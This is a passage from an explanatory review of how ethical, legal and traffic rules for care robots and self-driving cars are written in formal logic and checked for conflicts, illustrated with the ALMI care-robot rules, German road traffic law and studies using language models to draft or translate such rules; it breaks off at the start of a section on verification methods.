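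*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the exact meaning of a rule in terms of histories, which are sequences of timestamped events and readings. When a rule fires at time s, a response "within t" succeeds if the event occurs at some time from s to s + t, and a ban "within t" succeeds if the event does not occur in that interval. A history obeys the rule if the response or ban succeeds every time the rule fires.

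Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object that "unless" is ambiguous in ordinary language and propose replacing it with a chain of "if", "then" and "else". The SLEEC language gives "unless" a single meaning, so the ambiguity matters mainly to people who read the rules as English. The order of conditions matters when rewriting "unless" clauses (defeaters) as a chain, because the first true condition in a chain decides the outcome, whereas the last true defeater does so in SLEEC.

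Their other criticism, that words such as "undressed" and "highly distressed" come in degrees, is harder to answer. Assadi and Inverardi propose fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In their example, a user scores a top at 0.4, bottoms at 0.5 and a dress at 1, and counts as dressed from 0.8 upwards. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains. The robot must still either open them or leave them closed, so somebody has to choose the threshold. The advantage of this method is that the scores are written down and the user can change them. The SLEEC language already allows measures with ordered levels, such as light, moderate and strong wind, which is probably enough for many rules.

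### A fall and a fire

R2 and R3 can conflict when a fall and a fire happen at about the same time. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute a. R3 forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. R2 requires a call between minute a and minute a + 2. The robot can obey both only if the R2 window extends past minute 4, so a + 2 > 4, or a > 2.

A robot therefore cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds up to two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both by waiting until minute 4 has passed and calling before minute 5, although people would not want it to wait during a fire. The rules also conflict if the alarm sounded up to two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called, because the time it has left to call under R2 falls entirely within the ban.

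Calinescu and colleagues' explanation does not match their printed rules. They set the ban at four minutes in their table but refer to three in their prose, where they place the conflict anywhere in the three minutes after the fall. For a ban of b minutes and a deadline of d minutes, an alarm a minutes after the fall makes the rules incompatible when a ≤ b − d. The rules therefore conflict if the alarm comes within two minutes of the fall under the printed ban, or within one minute under a three-minute ban. The prose may describe the period in which the ban can delay a call, which is longer than the period in which it makes obeying both rules impossible.

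### The person who cannot answer

R3 is also the early version that treated any lack of assent as a refusal. For an unconscious person, "not humanAssents" is true, so the ban applies. When the ban ends after four minutes, R3 requires nothing, so a robot could leave the person on the floor indefinitely without breaking the rule.

The repaired rule, R3', deals with both faults. It keeps R3's trigger and four-minute deadline, but it shortens the ban to one minute and adds a measure, userResponsive, which the robot can obtain by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. The ban now applies only if the user reacts but does not assent:

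| User after the fall | humanAssents | userResponsive | Under R3 | Under R3' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | True | True | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Says no | False | True | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not react | False | False | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

With this repair, the robot needs software that can recognise whether a person is responding. If that software misclassifies a groan as a reply, the robot will treat a semi-conscious user as someone who has refused.

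R3' can still conflict with R2 when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at 10:00:00, and the user falls and refuses help at 10:01:15, before the robot has called. R2 requires a call by 10:02:00, but R3' forbids one until 10:02:15. A shorter ban would make this conflict less likely but still possible. Calinescu and colleagues describe control software that gives the smoke alarm priority while the robot is running, which would solve the problem, but the printed rule does not include this priority. Drafters could add a final defeater to R3', such as "unless smokeAlarmActive then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". The robot reads its measures at the moment of the fall, so the new defeater would cover alarms that started earlier, and the one-minute limit already covers alarms that start later.

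### Four faults and two ways to find them

A rule set can be faulty in four ways. Its rules conflict if some situation makes it impossible to obey them all. A rule is redundant if it adds nothing to the others. An over-restrictive set prevents the system from doing something it was built to do, and an insufficient set allows a harm the drafters wanted to prevent.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues find these faults with satisfiability checking, in which a program called a solver checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates all the rules into logic and uses the solver to search for a history with certain features. In the table, L(R) is the set of histories that obey the rules R, and r is the rule being checked.

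| Fault | The solver looks for a history in which | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | r fires and every rule holds | There is none: L(R) ∩ L(r fires) = ∅ |
| Redundancy | The other rules hold and r does not | There is none: L(R without r) ∩ L(r broken) = ∅ |
| Over-restrictiveness | The purpose p is achieved and every rule holds | There is none: L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅ |
| Insufficiency | The harm h occurs and every rule holds | There is one: L(R) ∩ L(h) ≠ ∅ |

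The rules for one dressing robot are over-restrictive. One rule requires it to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for half an hour, which is one of its purposes. ALMI's R1 may be insufficient because the robot must issue RemindLater if the user is busy at mealtime, but no rule requires the later reminder to reach the user.

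The same mistake can count as a different fault depending on how the drafters phrase their aims. Calinescu and colleagues classify the case of the unconscious person under R3 as over-restrictiveness, which is correct if the robot is meant to call within four minutes. If it is only meant to call at some point, R3 allows that, and the fault is insufficiency, because R3 also allows the robot never to call. Drafters should therefore write down both what they want the machine to do and what they fear.

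The test for conflicts in the table finds only rules that can never fire without a breach. It does not flag R3, because a fall without a fire causes no conflict. To find conflicts that depend on circumstances, the tool looks for a moment when a rule fires while other rules already block its response. Every conflict it reports this way is real, but it misses transitive conflicts, in which nothing yet blocks the response when the rule fires. Finding no conflicts is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a set of rules is consistent.

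Getir Yaman and colleagues compare two rules at a time. They write each rule as a process in a process algebra, a mathematical language for describing processes that run side by side. Each process allows some events and blocks others, and an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker runs both processes together and searches for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. In one of their examples, a drone must fly home within a minute when its battery is nearly empty, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The model checker returns a counterexample in which the battery warning comes first, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and the processes deadlock after another 47 seconds. The minute has then run out, so one rule requires the drone to fly home while the other forbids it.

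Checking rules in pairs keeps each search small, but it can miss a conflict that appears only when three rules apply together. For example, one rule might require a robot to phone the user's daughter within five minutes of a fall or, failing that, a neighbour within the next five. A second rule forbids phoning the daughter in the first five minutes, and a third forbids phoning the neighbour in the first ten. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three. A regulator should therefore ask for a check of the whole set, even if the developer has already compared every pair.

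### What the tools found in practice

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine case studies, including ALMI, a hospital triage assistant, a system that makes automated cars give way to emergency vehicles, and one that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers worked in small groups and wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 for each system. Each group reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran the tool.

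The tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency that the groups accepted as real. They rejected another six reports of insufficiency. The accepted faults total 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. A later paper on the tool gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. By any of these counts, careful people had missed dozens of faults. The conflicts were easy to miss because each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three measures, out of 20 to 33 in the system. The driver-monitoring system had eight of the conflicts and both cases of over-restrictiveness.

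The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop. The group took longer to decide what to do about the results, and added a rule in 60 per cent of the repairs. The participants co-wrote the paper but did not develop the method, and the study had no control group. It is stronger evidence that manual review misses faults than that outsiders could use the tool without help.

In the later paper, *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor test a version with clearer error reports. Each used the old version on some faults and the new one on others. With the new version, the average time to understand and resolve a fault was about 43 per cent lower for conflicts and about 52 per cent lower for insufficiencies. All four were faster with it, but they worked on a different system each time, and part of the gain came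 from an editor with autocomplete.

### Language models as drafting assistants

These tools treat terms as unrelated unless someone specifies how they are related. For example, a robot that mutes its notifications cannot deliver a warning at the same moment, but a solver will accept a rule set that requires both unless it is given that relation. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to generate candidate relations of this kind for the nine systems. A logical filter removed candidates that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged the rest.

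They accepted 53 of the 103 suggestions, but only 6 of the 25 for the emergency-vehicle system. The accepted relations exposed 13 new faults, including six rules that could never fire without causing a conflict. The earlier analysis had found no such rules in the same nine systems. GPT-4's successors would probably make fewer mistakes, but somebody has to review the suggestions because a false relation can make rules appear to conflict when they do not, and drafters might then weaken a sound rule to resolve it.

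The same researchers also compared ways of drafting. A lawyer and a doctor who mapped principles to capabilities systematically, but checked their work by hand, wrote 57 rules with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who worked without a method wrote 19 rules for another system, with no conflicts or redundancies, but left many of the system's capabilities uncovered. When both groups used the full method with automatic checks, they removed, within three rounds, every fault the tool found, though the work took at least twice as long. Regulators should expect a thorough first draft to contain contradictions and allow time to remove them.

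Language models can also explain a fault and propose a repair. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes to fix a set of four rules with deliberate errors. Both groups resolved all four when they had a language model to interpret the counterexamples, but each resolved two of four in a different set without it before time ran out. The participants liked the explanations but had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

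Two groups are too few to establish how large the benefit is. The measure of success also records only whether the conflict disappeared, not whether the new rules were any good. For example, deleting R2 would end ALMI's conflict between fire and refusal. The model may suggest removing a rule, so a person should check what would be lost with each repair as well as whether it ends the conflict.

### What deontic logic can express

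Philosophers have studied norms with deontic logic since the middle of the twentieth century. In this logic, O(p) means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. SLEEC rules have no operator for permission, so a drafter who wants the robot to be free to call after one minute can only leave the matter out. If somebody later adds a longer ban, no conflict appears, whereas in deontic logic the ban would contradict the permission. SLEEC users can get a similar result by listing "calls after one minute" as a purpose, since the SLEEC tool will then report the longer ban as over-restrictive.

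A SLEEC ban must also have a time limit, so that it cannot disable an action permanently. This makes it awkward to forbid an action for as long as a condition lasts. For example, if a robot must not open the curtains for 30 minutes because the user is undressed, it may keep them closed after the user has dressed, or open them too early if dressing takes 40 minutes.

Deontic logic has a well-known difficulty of its own with duties that arise when somebody has failed in another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the standard example comes from Roderick Chisholm in 1963. In a version for a care robot, c stands for "the robot calls for help" and t for "the robot tells the user that help is coming":

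1. The robot ought to call for help: O(c).
2. It ought to be that if the robot calls, it tells the user: O(c → t).
3. If the robot does not call, it ought not to tell the user that help is coming: ¬c → O(¬t).
4. The robot does not call: ¬c.

These sentences are compatible in ordinary language. In standard deontic logic, however, the first two imply O(t) and the last two imply O(¬t), and the logic does not allow both. Rewriting the second sentence as c → O(t) avoids the contradiction, but the sentence would then add nothing, because any statement of the form "if c, then …" is automatically true when c is false.

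Defeasible logics, whose rules hold only until a stronger reason defeats them, use a different kind of conditional. The rule "if the robot calls, it ought to tell the user" creates a duty only when the robot calls. Here the robot does not call, so its only duty about telling is not to mislead the user. The duty to call still stands, and the robot has breached it. If two rules apply and conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails.

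SLEEC's "otherwise" clause handles such cases more simply, but it loses information about breaches. Suppose a rule requires a robot to make a call within four minutes, or "otherwise" to alert a neighbour within the next two. A robot that never calls but alerts the neighbour in time has obeyed the rule, so an auditor who counts breaches will find none. Some defeasible deontic logics would record the missed call as a breach that the alert partly compensated for. SLEEC drafters can keep that information by having the system log each missed deadline as a separate event.

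Rankings can also replace long lists of exceptions. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, describe a car that must drive at no more than 30 km/h on ice, out of prudence, and at no less than 80 km/h on a motorway, out of respect for other drivers. No speed satisfies both rules on an icy motorway. An "ethical rule" then ranks the values behind them, so that prudence normally takes priority, although the order might be reversed if the car is on its way to an emergency department. One ranking can settle many conflicts at once, which is dangerous because they can include conflicts that nobody has examined. Defeaters are the better default for a regulator because, although they take more work, each one shows exactly which case the drafters considered.

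### Cases that no rule covers

Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge Alan Turing's objection that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A specification does not have to be that complete. R2, for example, covers only what the robot should do when the smoke alarm sounds. The objection also applies to a machine that learned its behaviour from examples, since its examples are finite. But such a machine may handle an unforeseen case more sensibly than a written rule would, which is a good reason to let learned software choose actions within limits set by rules.

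The objection still has force because the rules allow whatever they do not forbid. The test for insufficiency finds a gap only if somebody has listed the harm. A general fallback, such as stopping and alerting a person in any unfamiliar situation, helps only if the machine detects that the situation is unfamiliar. A rule can also go wrong in a case that it covers, as R3 does with the unconscious user, who met its conditions exactly.

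Calinescu and colleagues say that the field still lacks formal criteria for deciding when a rule set is sufficient. A statistical criterion could fill part of the gap. Reviewers who did not help draft the rules could check 300 randomly chosen scenarios for any in which the rules require or allow something unacceptable. If they found none, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one scenario in 100 has such a problem. This figure would apply only to scenarios like those in the sample, and it would depend on the reviewers' judgement. But a regulator could state it openly and ask for a larger sample where mistakes would be more serious.

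### Drafters who disagree

Software can show that two written rules conflict, but it cannot determine which should take priority. A doctor might want ALMI to call for help after every fall, while a disability campaigner might want it to respect a user's refusal for an hour. Each could write a consistent set of rules. Calinescu and colleagues accept that different interpretations of a value may prevent agreement altogether, and call for better methods of deliberation.

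Sometimes the drafters can leave the choice to the person it affects most. Getir Yaman and colleagues allow a rule to contain a constant whose value is set when the machine is installed, for instance to reflect its user's preferences. The length of ALMI's ban could be such a constant. The group would then only have to agree on a range. Part of that range follows from the earlier calculation, because any ban shorter than two minutes leaves the robot time to report a fire that starts after the fall. The doctor's patients could choose zero and the campaigner could choose 90 seconds. An hour would be too long unless a fire alarm overrode the refusal.

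This works less well when the choice puts other people at risk. A user in a block of flats should not be able to switch off R2, because a fire would endanger the neighbours too. Someone with authority over all the residents has to make that rule. The professionals who wrote the 233 rules had no such authority, and none of them is listed as having taken part as a user of the systems. A regulator who adopts a set like theirs should publish the options the drafters rejected and their reasons, so that the people affected by the machine can challenge the choice.

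## Turning road traffic law into a formal specification

A self-driving car has to obey law that already exists, whereas the drafters of a care robot's rules can choose their own wording. Researchers have made more progress in making existing law checkable for road traffic than for any other field. Much of their work concerns the German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO).

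*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-step method. Researchers first collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary. They then restate each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers can check. Next, they define each term as something a computer can calculate from positions and speeds. Finally, they combine the terms into a logical formula. Most of the legal choices are made in the second and third steps.

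### The safe-distance rule

Section 4(1) of the StVO, as translated in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), requires a driver "as a rule" to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to pull up safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops.

The formula follows from school physics. A car that brakes steadily at b metres per second squared from a speed of v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The following car also covers some ground at full speed before it starts to brake. It stops in time if the gap is at least:

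d = v_r t + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

- d is the smallest safe gap in metres, from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the following car (r, for rear) and the car in front (f), in metres per second.
- t is the following car's reaction time in seconds.
- b_r and b_f are the hardest braking each car can manage, in metres per second squared.

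Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the following car can brake at 8 m/s² and the car in front at 10 m/s². The following car needs 900/16 = 56.25 m to stop and the car in front needs 900/20 = 45 m, a difference of 11.25 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the following car travels another 9 m before braking, so the safe gap is about 20 m. With a reaction time of one second, it travels another 30 m before braking, and the safe gap is about 41 m.

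None of these parameters is in the statute. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 and 10.5 m/s², which gives a gap of only 11 m at the same speed. German driving schools teach drivers to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 m here. Each is an interpretation of "enough distance", so whoever chooses the parameters sets the legal standard. The required gap also depends on the road surface. If rain halved both cars' braking, the 20 m gap would have to grow to about 32 m.

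The formula also assumes that the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the one behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s, which can brake at 10 m/s², is following a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, which can brake at only 5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a safe distance of 9 + 45 − 40 = 14 m. But the formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop, and the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving unless it started about 16.5 m behind. A regulator who adopts the formula should require a second one for such cases.

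### A stop sign in temporal logic

Safe distance can be checked at a single instant, but many traffic rules concern the order of events. Researchers usually write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. The stop-sign rule in Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, is short enough to read aloud. With simplified names, it is:

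G((passing the stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) → O(G[0, 3 s](line ahead ∧ standing still)))

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". O means "at some moment up to now", and G[0, 3 s] means "throughout the next three seconds". The whole formula means that whenever the car passes a stop line at a stop sign with no working traffic light, it must already have stood still just before the line for three seconds.

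The StVO requires the driver to stop and give way. The researchers added the three-second figure. They also count a line as "ahead" only if it is within one metre, and a car as "standing still" if its speed is below 0.1 m/s.

Because O in the formula looks back to the start of the recording, a car that stopped properly at its first stop sign could drive through every later one and still satisfy the formula. The researchers avoid this by assuming that each recording contains only one junction. An auditor with the log of a whole journey would have to split it by junction first, or limit how far back O can look.

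### Comparing the formulas with recorded traffic

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways that followed each vehicle for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Keep to speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
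| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Do not stop; do not turn or reverse; leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% for each |
| All of the above | 36.6% |

The perfect scores mean little, because the recordings contained no situations that tested those rules. The safe-distance result is more informative, because the parameters were generous to human drivers. They assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which no human can match, so the 37 per cent who failed were too close on almost any reading of the law. In total, 63 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule, and the shares that broke each rule add up to about 65 per cent, so hardly any vehicle broke two in the few seconds it was recorded.

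The intersection study covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns, and the rule that traffic from the right goes first where no sign or light sets priority. In recordings from two German junctions, about 90 per cent of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. That figure overstates compliance, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. If a quarter of them had passed one, the 10 per cent that failed would be 40 per cent of those the rule applied to. Some drivers rolled slowly over the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it. In simulation, 18 per cent of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule.

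Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time that drivers followed too closely, rather than the share of vehicles that did so. It was about 8 per cent at a German merging point and about 4 per cent at a Chinese one. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. An earlier study had found far fewer breaches of safe distance, and Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-second reaction time they included.

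Recordings can also test the formulas. If nearly every driver appears to break a rule, the formula is probably wrong. When the figure is 37 per cent, the recordings cannot show whether the formula is too strict or many people drive too close. A regulator should not simply loosen a rule until most drivers pass, particularly in Britain, where the standard is that of the careful and competent driver.

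### Vague words and exceptions

Where the StVO is vague, the researchers took a number from a court ruling or legal commentary if they could find one, and otherwise chose their own.

| Term | Formal version | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues, from a court ruling on lorries |
| "Slightly higher" speed when passing a queue on the right | Up to 20 km/h faster | The motorway study, as a parameter that users can change |
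| Dense traffic | At least eight other vehicles within 20 m | Esterle and colleagues, for lack of an official value |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | The motorway study, as a parameter that users can change |

Under these definitions, a car travelling 15 km/h faster than its neighbour counts as both "slightly" and "substantially" faster. That may be defensible, because the two terms come from different rules with different purposes. But an engineer who reused one definition for the other rule would change what that rule requires.

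Section 4(1) also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. In the motorway study, a car with nothing ahead of it may brake at up to 2 m/s². A car behind another vehicle may brake up to 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle, or at any rate if it is already too close. Any harder braking counts as unnecessary. The formula refers only to vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer or a lost tyre would break the rule.

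The printed definition of unnecessary braking also contains an error. It counts braking as unnecessary whenever the statement "if the car is braking, then it is braking too hard" is true. That statement is automatically true when the car is not braking, so a car that is speeding up would count as braking unnecessarily. The researchers' software must have worked differently, since 95 per cent of vehicles passed. Regulators should therefore check that a published formula matches the program that applies it.

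Exceptions are easier to formalise if the law lists them. Esterle and colleagues put them into the condition that triggers the rule. In their formalisation, the ban on passing on the right applies when the car is not in a diverging or acceleration lane, traffic is not dense, and the road is either a motorway or outside a built-up area. If a missing bracket led a program to read this as "(all the other conditions) or a motorway", it would enforce the ban in every motorway traffic jam.

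The phrase "as a rule" in section 4(1) allows exceptions but does not list them. The motorway study specifies a single exception, which gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in.

Formalising can also expose contradictions in the law. The StVO gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but where a lane ends, it requires drivers to let vehicles merge alternately. Esterle and colleagues found nothing in the text that makes either rule an exception to the other, and called for a future version to clarify how they relate.

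### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to write new safe-driving rules instead of translating a statute. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines safe distances and right of way, and prescribes a response, such as braking, when a situation becomes dangerous. Its designers argue that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules, and that when one does occur, the rules show who caused it.

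RSS has a stricter formula for following distance, because it allows for the possibility that the following car is speeding up at a rate a while it reacts:

d = v_r t + at²/2 + (v_r + at)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

In the earlier example, with a one-second reaction time and a = 2 m/s², the gap grows from 41 m to 30 + 1 + 64 − 45 = 50 m.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis, because it does not come from national law. A car could satisfy it and still break the StVO. Esterle and colleagues point out that it checks the car against only one other road user at a time. A careful driver with a lorry close behind, for instance, leaves more room in front to be able to brake gently. A rule about only the car and the vehicle ahead does not require this. If the lorry then hits the car, the lorry is to blame under RSS, which may be fair but does not do enough to prevent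 the crash.

An advantage of RSS is that its assumptions are explicit. A legislature could resolve the objection about legal basis by adopting the formulas and choosing the parameters, but this would not resolve the objection about pairs.

### Crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction

Sometimes a car can obey one rule only by breaking another. For example, if a vehicle has broken down on a road with a solid white centre line, a car behind it must either cross the line or wait indefinitely.

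Minimum-violation planning deals with such cases by ranking the rules. The software compares possible paths on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a broken-down vehicle and five paths. The path that causes a collision ranks last. The top-ranked path passes the vehicle and returns to the original lane, which places it above paths that make similar progress but never return.

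Exact measurements almost never tie, so a difference of a millimetre on one rule could make every lower rule irrelevant. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into levels and combine the levels into one score. The best path is the one with the lowest score. In an invented example with three rules and levels from 0 to 15, the score is 256 times the level for the top rule, plus 16 times the level for the second, plus the level for the third. One level on a higher rule always outweighs the rules below it, because the second and third rules together add at most 15 × 16 + 15 = 255, and the third alone adds at most 15.

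| Path | Collision | Delay | Crossing the line | Score if delay ranks above the line | Score if the line ranks above delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 0 | 240 | 15 |
| Pass in a gap and return | 0 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 66 |
| Pass in a gap and stay on the wrong side | 0 | 2 | 15 | 47 | 242 |
| Pass into oncoming traffic | 15 | 0 | 4 | 3,844 | 3,904 |

The car passes and returns under the first ranking, but waits behind the wreck under the second. Neither ranking matches German law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty rules derived from German court decisions on the solid white line. One allows drivers to cross the line only in exceptional cases. Another forbids them to cross it to overtake a vehicle that has stopped to let oncoming traffic pass before turning left. A car that ranks avoiding delay above not crossing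 the line would overtake that vehicle too.

As with the care robot, a written exception is a better default than a ranking. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A ranking can still be a fallback for unforeseen conflicts, if the car logs each use for an inspector to review.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys a more flexible kind of ranking called a rulebook, which can leave two rules unranked if nobody has the authority to rank them. According to Halder and colleagues, the drawback is that the software may then find several best paths and have no way to choose between them.

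The Highway Code has an unwritten hierarchy. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) note in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* that a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They turned the Code into 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and labelled each action "must" or "should" according to whether it has legal backing. Their program does not include the hierarchy or check for conflicts. It only advises the car, which makes the final decision, so an auditor would also need a record of why the car rejected any advice.

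### Translating the law with language models

Experts took a long time to write these formulas, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) used language models to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, and tested the models on 50 rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), GPT-4 reached 72.91 per cent accuracy when it reasoned step by step.

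In a September 2026 study, Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1, by then an old model, to translate the twenty solid-line rules into Prolog. They compared three methods. In the new one, the model received no examples. It identified who may or must do what, described the traffic scene including facts the rule leaves unstated, mapped the result to logic, and wrote the code. In the other two, the model received 19 worked examples and translated the rules directly, from either ordinary English or a more regular form of English. People then judged whether each program ran and was faithful to the rule.

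The new method translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 for direct translation from ordinary English and 11 for translation from the regular form. This is weak evidence that the new method is better, because it disagreed with direct translation from ordinary English on only five rules and was right on four of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 38 per cent of the time.

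The errors are more useful to a regulator than the ranking of methods:

- **Wrong connective.** Translating from ordinary English, the model wrote that a lane was for traffic going straight ahead *and* turning left, where the rule said *or*.
- **Missing cause.** No method captured that a driver must not start to overtake *because* the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.
- **Lost time.** "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban, since ordinary Prolog has no operators for time.
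- **No numbers.** The model turned "safe distance" into a term of that name without saying how many metres it meant.

All three methods also failed on two rules that do not tell a driver what to do. Under one, crossing the line does not in itself break the separate ban on overtaking. Under the other, a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. A court needs such rules to decide who was at fault, but a translation project that tested only instructions to drivers would miss them.

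Newer models would probably confuse "and" with "or" less often, but they still could not extract numbers that the statute does not contain. A model that chose a value itself, such as 0.3 seconds, would be making law.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) instead uses the language model to propose driving actions. A separate program rejects any action that it cannot show to be safe and, where possible, lawful under traffic rules that people have formalised. A mistake by the model may produce a poor suggestion, but it does not change the rules.

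*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for hand-written rules that uses no language model and does not translate a statute. Its main example requires a car to stay more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead, assuming that vehicle keeps its present acceleration. In one test, a car approaches a fork at 5 m/s. In the right-hand lane, it would be 5.5 m behind a vehicle moving at 2 m/s. The gap would close in 5.5/3 ≈ 1.8 seconds, so the checker reports a violation. The left-hand lane passes because the vehicle there is also moving at 5 m/s.

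The checker is correct, but a regulator could easily mistake its rule for the two-second gap that driving instructors teach. Two cars at the same speed never collide if neither brakes, so the checker would pass a car driving 3 m behind another at 30 m/s, even though Section 4(1) of the StVO exists because the car in front may brake.

### Whether formal rules take interpretation away from the courts

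Legislators often choose vague words so that courts can apply a rule to cases nobody foresaw. Legal philosophers call this open texture. The objection to formalizing such rules is that a formula fixes their meaning in advance, so engineers end up making decisions meant for courts.

Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that a vehicle proved to satisfy its formalised traffic rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. This goes too far, because German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for most of the damage it causes, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The StVO also includes a general duty not to endanger others, which no list of formulas can fully capture. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are vague because courts often lack evidence, which a car's recordings would supply. But a recording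 can show that two cars were 25 m apart without showing whether that was far enough.

No one can prove that a formula means the same as the law. Westhofen and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center call this the congruence problem in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). For example, the German paper *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) formalises the duty to let people use a zebra crossing if they recognisably want to, and acknowledges that its own legal analysis strongly shaped the resulting rules. Someone has to decide whether, say, a person standing at the kerb with a phone recognisably wants to cross.

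*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) adds that following the rules that are easiest to formalise does not ensure that a car complies with the law as a whole. A regulator who checked only speed limits and stop lines would therefore learn little about whether the car drives with due care.

The best reply is that someone still has to choose a number when the rule is vague, as with the care robot. Without a public formula, the manufacturer sets the car's following distance in private, and a court might not learn of it until after a crash. Courts also set numbers, as they did with the 10 km/h figure for overtaking lorries. But a court hears both sides about one case, while a parameter applies to a whole fleet before anyone has argued about it.

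A regulator can leave room for the courts by writing two formulas for a vague rule, one for clear breaches and one for clear compliance. At 30 m/s, for example, a gap to the car ahead of less than 20 m might always count as a breach and one of more than 50 m as compliance. A court or the regulator would judge the cases in between. Lawyers could test both formulas on the facts of decided cases. If a court ruled that 25 m was too close, the regulator would raise the lower limit, and every car would need the new number.

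## Verifying that a system follows its rules

A machine may break its rules even if the rules are consistent. To show that it obeys them, a developer can prove properties of the program that makes the decisions, check a model of the whole design against the rules, or install a second program that intervenes while the machine is running.

| Method | What it shows | What the maker needs | When to choose it |
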